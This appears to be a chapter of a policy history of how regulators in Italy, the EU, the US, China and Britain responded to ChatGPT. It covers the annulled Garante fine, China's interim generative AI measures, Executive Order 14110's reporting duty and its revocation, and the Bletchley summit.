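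OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 (day 1,204) it annulled the Garante's entire decision. The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case. It did not examine the other nine or rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

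The dispute was about the GDPR's "one-stop shop". A company with its main or only EU base in one member state deals mainly with that state's authority, the lead authority, over data processing that affects people in several countries. A company without an EU base can face every national authority separately, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. On 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base. The GDPR has no explicit rule for cases already under way when a company gains such a base.

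The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, and that only continuing breaches had to go to Ireland. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The board had written that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the judge read "mainly" as leaving room for finished ones too. The judge also thought it backwards to make an authority's power depend on first deciding what kind of breach had occurred.

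That gives companies and regulators a clear rule, but it may also leave no authority able to act. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, points out that the court never showed how Ireland could gain power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base. If Ireland has no such power, no authority can punish what OpenAI did at launch. The critique applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU base that a dozen European authorities are investigating. DeepSeek could open an office in one EU country shortly before a fine and halt all the pending cases. The critique suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

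The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has temporarily removed the decision from its website. The judgment did not annul the emergency order of March 2023, which was never part of the lawsuit. The judge noted that the GDPR still lets any affected authority take provisional measures in urgent cases. A national regulator could therefore probably issue an emergency order like Italy's against a company with an Irish base, but would find it much harder to impose a penalty afterwards.

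### The European task force and the US inquiry

Other European authorities, including those of Spain, France, Poland and several German states, opened inquiries in the spring of 2023, and in April the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) came out on 24 May 2024 (day 541). It gave only "preliminary views" while the national inquiries continued, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The task force did take a position on false answers, finding that OpenAI's warnings to users were helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reported.

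Unlike the task force, national authorities could impose penalties, but Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that none except Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. Some of the other authorities' cases may have stalled when OpenAI opened its Irish base, because those authorities then had to consider handing them over to Ireland's.

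In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had also begun to investigate OpenAI. The investigation became public on 13 July 2023 (day 225), when The Washington Post published the FTC's demand for information. According to Fortune (2023), the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the law by collecting public data and publishing false information through its chatbot. The 20-page demand contained 49 inquiries, according to the law firm Mintz (2023), which thought the investigation could end in a fine or a negotiated settlement. The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which banned unfair or deceptive business practices long before chatbots existed.

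Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a letter accusing the FTC of trying to regulate AI without authority from Congress and of threatening protected speech. He added that ChatGPT had helped to draft the letter. Regulators that rely on old powers are vulnerable to this kind of objection, because anyone who dislikes the result can argue that the legislature never meant those powers to cover it.

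The FTC inquiry has not led to any publicly known charge, fine or settlement with OpenAI. OpenAI was legally required to answer the FTC's demand, but the inquiry did not require it to change ChatGPT. Italy got changes within a month because the Garante could restrict the service first and investigate afterwards.

### China's rules for generative AI

China's regulators had a head start because they had been working on synthetic media throughout 2022. They published draft rules on "deep synthesis" in January and signed the final version on 25 November, coincidentally five days before ChatGPT's release. The rules expressly covered services that imitate human conversation or writing. From 10 January 2023 (day 41), providers had to verify their users' identities and label generated content. Services that could influence public opinion also had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment.

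The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures specifically for generative AI on 11 April 2023 (day 132), coincidentally the same day the Garante set its conditions for OpenAI. The public had until 10 May to comment on the draft. The Cyberspace Administration and six other government bodies published the final text on 13 July (day 225) and called the measures "interim". They took effect on 15 August (day 258).

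The regulators made the rules considerably milder in those three months:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services for the mainland public, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
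| Training data | Providers must guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unlawful answers | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop and remove the content, correct the model and report the case, with no fixed period for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
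| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension or closure, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, with no separate fine |

The most important change was to the accuracy duty. No company could have guaranteed true answers from a language model in 2023, so under the draft every provider would have been in breach from its first day. The final version requires providers to work towards accuracy rather than guarantee it. It makes the same change for training data, which no company could check line by line.

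Dropping the fines made only a limited difference. The maximum in the draft was roughly $14,000, which was trivial for a large technology company. Regulators kept the power to suspend a service and could still impose penalties, including much larger fines, under China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws.

China's regulators were willing to compromise on the accuracy of chatbot output, but they kept the political requirements. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that calls for overthrowing the state or harms national unity.

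Several things made the drafting fast. The measures are administrative rules, so the regulators did not need a vote in China's legislature. They based the measures on existing laws and reused tools from their earlier rules on algorithms and deep synthesis, including the registry and the security assessment. The text is short, with 24 articles, and leaves a lot to the judgment of the officials who apply it. Companies and academics could comment on the draft, but no opposition party or independent court could delay it.

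It also helped that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and that Chinese companies were only beginning to show competing products. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March (day 106) but did not open it to the general public until 31 August (day 274), about two weeks after the measures took effect. Chinese regulators could therefore set conditions before domestic chatbots had a mass audience, whereas the Garante had to interrupt a service that 1.8 million people in Italy were already using.

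If the published draft is taken as the point of recognition, China's recognition lag was 132 days, its decision lag 93 days and its implementation lag 33 days, for a total of 258. Officials must have begun writing well before they published the draft, so the true recognition lag was shorter and the true decision lag was longer, but the total is the same. That is very quick for rules that covered a whole industry, given that Italy's order covered only one company.

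### What the speed achieved

The best argument for acting early is that OpenAI changed its product. The Cross-Border Data Forum article, which harshly criticizes the lack of lasting penalties, credits Italy's order with the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age check, all within weeks. It also argues that European pressure led OpenAI and others to set up offices in Europe, and that the companies would have done none of this voluntarily.

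OpenAI had evidently begun to prepare for European law before the Garante stepped in, though it may have expected regulators to do so. It had drafted a data protection assessment on 24 February 2023 and founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order. The order's effect on timing is much clearer, since OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions two days before the deadline.

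OpenAI had good reason to settle quickly with Italy's regulator, the first to act, because several other authorities were opening inquiries and a block across the whole EU would have been far more serious than one in Italy. The Italian market itself probably didn't motivate OpenAI, since ChatGPT's monthly users there were less than 2 percent of UBS's worldwide estimate for January.

It is harder to argue that Italy responded to a leap in AI capability. The Garante had used the same power eight weeks earlier, with similar concerns about children, against Replika, which was not generally seen as a breakthrough. A software fault prompted the ChatGPT inquiry. Although GPT-4 was already out, none of the nine conditions limited what the model could do or required OpenAI to test it for dangerous abilities. The Garante could have issued almost the same order against a much weaker chatbot with the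 same number of users and the same privacy notice.

False statements about people are the partial exception, because they come from the way language models work. Regulators in Rome, Brussels, Washington and Beijing all raised the problem, but none solved it. The Garante accepted a form and a promise of more research from OpenAI, and the breaches it fined in 2024 did not include inaccurate answers. The European task force found OpenAI's efforts insufficient but could not order anything. The FTC sent OpenAI questions about the problem. China's regulators first demanded accuracy, then required only an effort to improve it.

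China's measures can more plausibly be called a response to the new technology. Regulators wrote them for generative AI, and the measures covered training data, which the deep synthesis rules had barely touched. If chatbots had been much weaker, the regulators might have relied on the rules they already had. But their main concern was what chatbot output might reach the public, and the security assessment was mostly about influence on public opinion. The measures did not require tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon.

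Some of these limits are a reasonable trade-off for acting quickly. A privacy regulator should not decide on its own how capable an AI model may be, and a regulator that waited for perfect powers in 2023 would have done nothing. The Italian order and the Chinese measures both responded to ChatGPT as a product and imposed obligations while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, but they did much less to address more capable AI.

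Both regulators' reach also depended on a company offering something to the public, so a laboratory that did not release its most capable model could have avoided both. China's final text exempts organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to people in the mainland. The GDPR applies to a company with no European base only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behavior there.

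## From the White House meeting to Executive Order 14110

While Congress held hearings, the White House worked on measures that needed no vote. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies on 4 May 2023 (day 155), and the companies made public promises about safety on 21 July (day 233). President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October (day 334). The order gave federal agencies about 150 tasks and required the developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, within hours of taking office.

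### Before the May meeting

A small group in the White House had taken AI seriously since 2021. One of them was Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who later became Biden's special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he says that research published in 2020 had convinced the group that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power. They worked on restricting exports of advanced chips to China throughout 2021 and 2022, and the restrictions came out in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT was released.

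ChatGPT can't have surprised these people much, but their work had been about what China could buy, and it gave the White House no plan for what American companies might release. Buchanan also admits he had believed that someone, perhaps the president, makes a decision "and then it all happens". The export controls, which the group wanted from the start, took more than a year of argument between departments.

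Biden tried ChatGPT in March 2023. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes how Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, carried a laptop into the Oval Office to show him. Biden had just given the National Medal of Arts to Bruce Springsteen, who comes from New Jersey. Quartz reported that Biden's first prompt was therefore about a lawsuit between New Jersey and his own state, Delaware, and that he and Prabhakar then asked the chatbot to explain the case to a first grader. The medal ceremony was on 21 March, so the demonstration took place between day 111 and day 121. Italy's regulator issued its emergency order restricting ChatGPT on day 120, about when Biden first used it.

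### Four chief executives and their promises

The May meeting lasted more than an hour and was the first at the White House for the leading AI chief executives since ChatGPT's release, according to The Spokesman-Review. The White House (2023) listed ten senior officials as attending, among them Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients. The executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Biden dropped in and told them they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. The discussion covered openness about AI systems, ways of testing them and protection against attackers. According to the official account, the executives agreed that day only to continue the discussions.

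Fortune (2023) reported three announcements beyond what the meeting produced. The administration would spend $140 million on seven new research institutes, AI developers would let the public test their systems at a hacker convention in August, and the White House budget office would issue guidance "in the next few months" on how federal agencies should use AI. The budget office published a draft in November and the final version in March 2024, almost eleven months after the meeting.

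If the meeting counts as the White House's first official step, the White House had a recognition lag of 155 days, compared with 98 for Congress. Biden's advisers had discussed AI before the meeting, so 155 days slightly overstates the lag.

The account of what happened next comes mostly from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who told Deccan Herald that officials asked the four companies to draw up safety rules for themselves. Microsoft submitted suggestions, and Raimondo sent them back with instructions to add more promises. Smith called the approach "brilliant" because it spared the government from inventing rules that might prove impractical. He had reason to favor it, since it let his company write the first draft. Still, Raimondo did not accept the first offer, and a government with few AI specialists may have had no quicker way to find out what the companies could do.

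On 21 July, 78 days after the meeting, the White House announced commitments from the original four companies and from Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. The seven promised to test their models internally and with outsiders, share information about risks, and develop watermarks or other signs to identify AI-generated content. More companies signed in September, bringing the total to 15, as Buchanan told the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024).

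These voluntary commitments contained little that was new. Most of the companies were already using outside testers, according to Deccan Herald. The commitments probably served mainly as a first draft for the executive order, which made sharing test results a legal duty.

### Drafting the order

Bruce Reed, Zients's deputy, led the work on the order. The participants give Biden much of the credit for its speed. In *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), Zients recalled Biden telling his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden believed that the government had acted too late on social media, a regret that senators had also voiced at their May hearing. His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and his council of science advisers discussed it at two more.

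Zients and Reed had good reason to flatter the president on the day he signed the order, but their account has some independent support. Officials who want something from a president's chief of staff tend to get it quickly, and this project belonged to the chief of staff's own office. Buchanan similarly said a year later, about permits for new data centers, that when Zients cared about something, "the government does move much faster."

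In June 2023, Buchanan became special adviser on AI. That month, Biden met civil society groups in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. He also discussed AI over lunch that month with Barack Obama, who then consulted company leaders, campaigners and academics on the administration's behalf, Good Morning America reported. By August, Prabhakar was telling reporters that the White House was speeding up its work on an order.

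Reed recalled that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard that three seconds of recorded speech were enough to clone a voice. Biden therefore made labeling AI content a priority. Reed also joined Biden at Camp David to watch the latest "Mission: Impossible" film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and said that the president "saw plenty more to worry about". The film anecdote has been widely repeated, but the link between Biden's worries and the order's text is clearer for labeling.

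Labor and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing in the order, and the American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met with officials. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former administration official, said that the use of AI by police and border agencies was one of the hardest subjects inside the government. The final text was 63 pages long and covered weapons, hiring, housing, health care, privacy and visas for scientists, among other subjects.

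Biden and his aides went through the order in the Oval Office on 26 October, in a meeting planned for 30 minutes that lasted 70. He signed it four days later, 179 days after the meeting with the four companies and two days before Britain's AI summit opened.

### Tasks for agencies and a duty for companies

Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, each with a deadline. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives the full text, and these are some of the tasks on safety and security:

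| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Commerce Department | Require reports from developers of the most powerful models |
| 90 days | Commerce Department | Propose a rule making cloud companies report when foreigners train large models on their computers |
| 90 days | Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure | Assess the risks of AI in sectors such as energy and transport |
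| 180 days | Department of Homeland Security | Write AI safety guidelines for infrastructure operators |
| 270 days | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write guidelines for testing and developing AI models |
| 240 days after the infrastructure guidelines | National security adviser and budget office | Get agencies to begin making those guidelines mandatory |

The first task mattered most to the companies. The American duty also covered unreleased models, which Italy's order and China's rules did not. A company developing a sufficiently powerful model, or showing an intention to, had to tell the government about its current and planned training, how it would keep intruders out, who held the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone copying the model would need them.

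The reporting duty covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as broad, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for an amateur to build a biological weapon, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control through deception. Nobody can be sure whether a model fits that description before training it, so the order added a compute threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, had a threshold a thousand times lower.

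Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report them too, whether or not they were training anything. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs more slowly, but the two thresholds evidently belonged together, since the government would know about any machine that could produce a reportable model within weeks.

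The tests were "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on how to do it, but the reporting was to begin after 90. So until the guidance was ready, the order required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

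The stopgap covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had not tested for biological risks had no biological results to report. *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka, 2024), a legal analysis that favors the order, describes this testing as mandatory, which overstates the requirement. The order also gave no one the power to stop a release, so a developer could tell the Commerce Department that its model helped with bioweapons and then legally put it on sale.

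### Acting without Congress

A president runs the executive branch and can tell its departments how to use the powers they already have. This authority was enough for most of the order, but it did not extend to independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden could only encourage to act.

Biden needed statutory authority to impose duties on private companies, and his lawyers relied on two older laws. To require reports from AI developers, they used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. The order linked the reports to the act by describing them as a way to ensure a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI for national defense. For the cloud companies, they used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies during a national emergency. A state of emergency over foreign cyberattacks had existed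 since 2015, so Biden did not have to declare a new one. In a message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, he said he was taking additional steps under the existing emergency.

Under existing statutes, Biden could not create a licensing agency like the one Altman had asked senators for, secure new funding, or keep dangerous models off the market. Experts who spoke to TIME thought he had reached the limits of what a president could do about AI. "We have very little control over what companies put out in the United States," Buchanan said at a December 2024 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, according to its transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024).

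Critics still thought Biden had gone too far. Some in Congress and industry wanted to revoke the order or at least "defang" the parts that applied to companies, according to Raul and Mushka. Senator Ted Cruz, who had accused the Federal Trade Commission of regulating AI without authority, called the order's safety measures barriers to innovation. Critics also objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to ensure the country could make enough steel and weapons in an emergency, not to authorize permanent monitoring of software developers.

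Raul and Mushka answer that Congress has amended the act many times, that courts usually defer to presidents on national security, and that both Trump and Biden used the act during the coronavirus pandemic. They also point to the government's power to review foreign investments, which rests on the same act. The comparisons with the pandemic orders and the investment reviews are poor. The pandemic orders were meant to increase the production of medical equipment, which is what the act is for, and Congress itself added the investment reviews in 1988 but never added anything about AI models.

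A better precedent is the Commerce Department's practice of surveying companies about the country's industrial base, which it also does under the Defense Production Act. Asking an AI developer what it is training and how it protects the resulting model is fairly similar to asking a manufacturer about its suppliers. If Biden had used the act to license or ban models, the charge of overreach would have been hard to answer. The defense seems reasonable for a reporting requirement, though no judge ever ruled on the question.

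Cruz also attacked the people behind the policy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, and in 2024 Cruz wrote that fellows hired this way were shaping AI policy to benefit their organizations' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) found that Buchanan had entered the White House under this law. His research center at Georgetown had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had been a major early investor in Anthropic.

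Buchanan replied that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The documents establish the connection but do not show a donor dictating policy, and the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. The Examiner ties him most closely to the restriction on chip exports. The order's reporting duty applied only to very expensive models, so it burdened Anthropic more than it did most of its smaller competitors.

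### How much of the work got done

The White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2024) on 29 January that agencies had finished every 90-day task. In a second *Fact Sheet* (2024), on 30 October, it claimed that agencies had completed more than a hundred tasks in the order's first year, all on schedule.

Stanford HAI split the order into 150 requirements and looked beyond the White House's own announcements for evidence that each had been met, such as an official document or a working website. Stanford HAI (2024) gives the details for the first deadline, and Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* gives the totals for the second.

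| Tasks due within | White House count | Stanford HAI count |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (28 January 2024) | All done | 11 of 21 confirmed |
| 180 days (27 April 2024) | All done | 49 of 69 confirmed |
| 270 days (26 July 2024) | All done | None published |

The second row includes the first because the 180-day total covers everything due by then. The confirmed share rose from 52 to 71 percent.

Unconfirmed tasks may still have been finished. Of the ten that Stanford could not confirm in January, eight were visibly in progress and only two had left no separate evidence. Some secrecy was also justified, such as the Department of Homeland Security's decision not to publish nine agencies' assessments of how AI might help someone attack the power grid. The White House's word is the only evidence that the 270-day tasks were completed, and Buchanan repeated it at CSIS when he said that the administration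 had delivered "100 percent" on time.

Other checks were narrower. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed 13 selected requirements that were due within 150 days. It credited the White House with setting up an AI council and a hiring task force, and the budget office with bringing together the agencies' chief AI officers, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says Some Requirements Under Trustworthy AI EO Have Been Achieved*. Agencies did somewhat worse on a later deadline in the budget office's guidance. Stanford's RegLab, a research group, found that 19 of the 24 largest agencies published their compliance plans on time.

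Hiring is harder to measure. The White House counted more than 250 AI specialists hired by October 2024, but Buchanan later told ChinaTalk that the figure for 2023 and 2024 was probably over a thousand. He may have used a broader definition.

The agencies seem to have worked unusually fast. Stanford researchers, who had found poor compliance with earlier AI orders, called this progress swift. But an agency could finish a task without changing anything outside the government. The order required the Commerce Department to "propose" a reporting rule for cloud companies within 90 days. The department did so in January 2024, and the White House could count the task as done, though cloud companies did not have to follow a proposed rule. A year later, the department had still not made the rule final.

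### The reporting duty and the rule that never became final

The duty on AI developers went further. By 29 January 2024 (day 425), the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from them, and the White House wrote that these companies "now must share this information". This requirement was the first binding federal measure on frontier AI after ChatGPT. The White House had adopted the order 179 days after the May meeting, and this part of it took effect within another 91 days.

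Raul and Mushka noted that some commentators believed no existing model had reached 10^26 operations, which led to some confusion about whether anyone had to report. But the duty also covered plans for future models, so a company could owe the government a report before it had trained anything that large. According to the White House, companies had told the Commerce Department about their test results, training plans and clusters by October 2024. The department published neither the reports nor an account of what it did with them, which is why Stanford had marked the duty as "in progress" rather than confirmed.

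The department needed a regulation to turn these demands into a regular system. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, published a draft on 11 September 2024 (day 651), titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Developers would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

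The draft attracted criticism for relying on computing power. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the thresholds. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. The executive order had allowed for updates to the number for this reason. Such thresholds are still practical because a company knows how much computation it plans to use before it begins, and an official can check the figure without understanding the model.

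The public comment period ended in October, and the presidential election followed in November. The rule was still a draft when the order it was based on was revoked on 20 January 2025, 131 days after the draft was published.

### The revocation and what came after

Trump had promised in his party's platform to repeal the order. He did so on his first day in office (day 782), in an order that also canceled many of Biden's decisions unrelated to AI. The reporting duty had been in force for just under a year.

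Three days later, Trump signed a replacement. It made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and directed agencies to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim. It also called for an action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 (day 966). The plan focused on faster development, data centers and exports. The new policy also included the December 2025 order against state AI laws, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 16 December.

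Much of what the order produced outlasted its revocation. Agencies did not have to withdraw their published reports, and companies could keep using NIST's guidelines, which had always been voluntary. The budget office replaced its guidance on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025, but the new version kept the chief AI officers. The Commerce Department's AI safety institute continued under a new name. The repeal also did not affect the companies' promises from July 2023, which had never depended on the order, though it is unclear how much those promises still mattered by then.

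Buchanan had predicted in December 2024 that there would be "far more continuity than not". He was right about much of the government's own work, but the binding requirements on companies disappeared. The reports were no longer legally required, just as models were growing past the threshold.

A final regulation requiring the reports would have outlasted the order, at least for a while, because an agency that wants to repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. The Commerce Department did not publish a draft until 226 days after the first reports were due. If it had begun in January 2024, it might have finished by the summer. Trump could still have declined to enforce the rule, or abolished it with help from Congress, but he could not have revoked it just by signing an order on his first afternoon in office.

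The order's schedule had a similar problem, because it left the steps that would have bound companies until after an election the president might lose. Biden's staff had put the quickest tasks first, which made sense for a fast-moving technology. The infrastructure guidelines were due in April 2024, and agencies then had 240 days to begin making them mandatory. That deadline fell on 23 December 2024, four weeks before Trump's inauguration.

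Raul and Mushka wrote in February 2024 that the order's requirements would almost certainly be in force before the EU's AI Act, and they were right. But the American reporting duty ended 194 days before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Biden's defenders can fairly say that the choice in 2023 was between an order that was easy to revoke and no measure at all, since Congress passed no comparable law. For a year, the government learned things about the most powerful models that it would not otherwise have known.

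Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI contains some tasks similar to those in Biden's Executive Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but leaves national security oversight of advanced models voluntary.

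## The Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November 2023 (days 336 and 337 after ChatGPT's release), just after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It also created the first government institute for testing advanced AI models. The government had planned neither when it published its AI policy that March. The summit produced no binding measure. The institute was still operating three years later, but it still had no legal right to access models before their release.

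### Britain's change of course

In the white paper published on 29 March (day 119), ministers proposed no new AI law or regulator. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own fields. That works fairly well for AI with a single purpose, such as software that reads scans, which a health regulator can check. But no regulator was clearly responsible for general-purpose models, which don't belong to a single field.

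Ministers planned to deal with such models separately, through a taskforce on foundation models that they announced on 13 March (day 103) in a review of foreign and defense policy. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave the taskforce £100 million on 24 April (day 145). If the March announcement counts as the first official step, Britain's recognition lag was 103 days, close to the US Congress's 98 days.

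The taskforce's original job was mainly to get AI into use. Its funding was for infrastructure and for public services to buy AI, with the first pilots due within six months, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers also mentioned safety, largely as a way to give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt AI.

Sunak's emphasis had changed by 24 May (day 175), when Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic came to Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic growth to the dangers of AI. He asked why they had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The center did not publish it until 30 May, so either Sunak had heard about it early or TIME's sources confused two conversations. All three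 executives also agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release, a promise no other government had obtained.

Two weeks later, on 7 June (day 189), Sunak announced the summit. On 7 September (day 281), ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It had begun 136 days earlier as a fund for adopting AI. Its new mission was to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework", as the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) put it.

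Sunak also had political reasons for hosting the summit. His party was far behind in the polls and had to face an election by January 2025. One analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder* thought he needed it to project success at home.

### A summit in 147 days

Sunak announced the summit on the day he met Biden in Washington, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that he had sought the president's backing to host it. That left 147 days before the summit, very little time for international diplomacy.

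The organizers kept the subject narrow and the guest list short. On 4 September (day 278) they published five objectives, most of them about frontier AI. They invited only about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. Preparatory talks with the Royal Society and other bodies let more people contribute their views without attending the summit.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the country estate where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War. Organizers put up more than ten temporary structures there and accredited guests at a stadium in nearby Milton Keynes, according to *Scaling the summit*, an account by FCDO Services, a government agency whose staff volunteered for the summit.

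Officials probably saved the most time by not attempting a treaty, which would have required them to settle what each country must do, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a country that refused.

China's attendance was the hardest diplomatic question. In June, the government had spoken of working with "likeminded allies" in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. In September, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed that Britain had invited China, just after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which the researcher denied. According to The Independent, Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding a leading AI nation.

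Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, criticized the invitation to China. Sunak replied on 26 October that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). He presumably needed American consent too, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*.

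China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, who shared a stage with US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the first day. Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, took this as a reference to American restrictions on chip exports, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier. Wu also joined government leaders in closed meetings on the second day, although nobody publicly acknowledged this at the time, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023).

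### What the participants agreed

The summit had five main outcomes:

| Outcome | Participants | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies, 27 October | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Each company published how it handled the risks of its models |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Shared concern about frontier AI and a promise to cooperate |
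| Testing statement, 2 November | 10 countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Governments to take part in testing new models before and after release |
| Scientific report | All countries present | A review of the evidence, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Further summits | South Korea and France as hosts | Meetings about six and twelve months later |

None of this was legally binding. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to work together and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangers. They set no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and left each country free to choose its own rules. The seven companies that published safety policies were the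 same seven that had made promises at the White House in July.

The testing statement was the most practical of the texts, but some accounts overstate how many countries signed it. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia were among the countries that signed a joint commitment to testing before release. Cuéllar then led the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank whose staff had helped the British prepare. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists only ten countries and the EU, and includes none of those four. China had endorsed general concern about frontier AI but had not joined the plan for testing it.

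The governments that did join promised little. They planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing. The companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models, but the participants did not settle what would happen if a model did badly.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that some participants wanted to go further. Several expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers might have to prove some models safe before releasing them, or that governments should test models during training. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

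The G7, a group of seven large democracies, had meanwhile started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October (day 334), the day Biden signed his order, its leaders published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's eleven points include testing models for dangers, publicly reporting their limitations, protecting them from theft and labeling AI-generated content. It too is voluntary, but participants at Bletchley expected it to set a baseline for the leading developers. The G7 could agree on more detail than the Bletchley governments did, partly because its members were close allies, but China was not involved.

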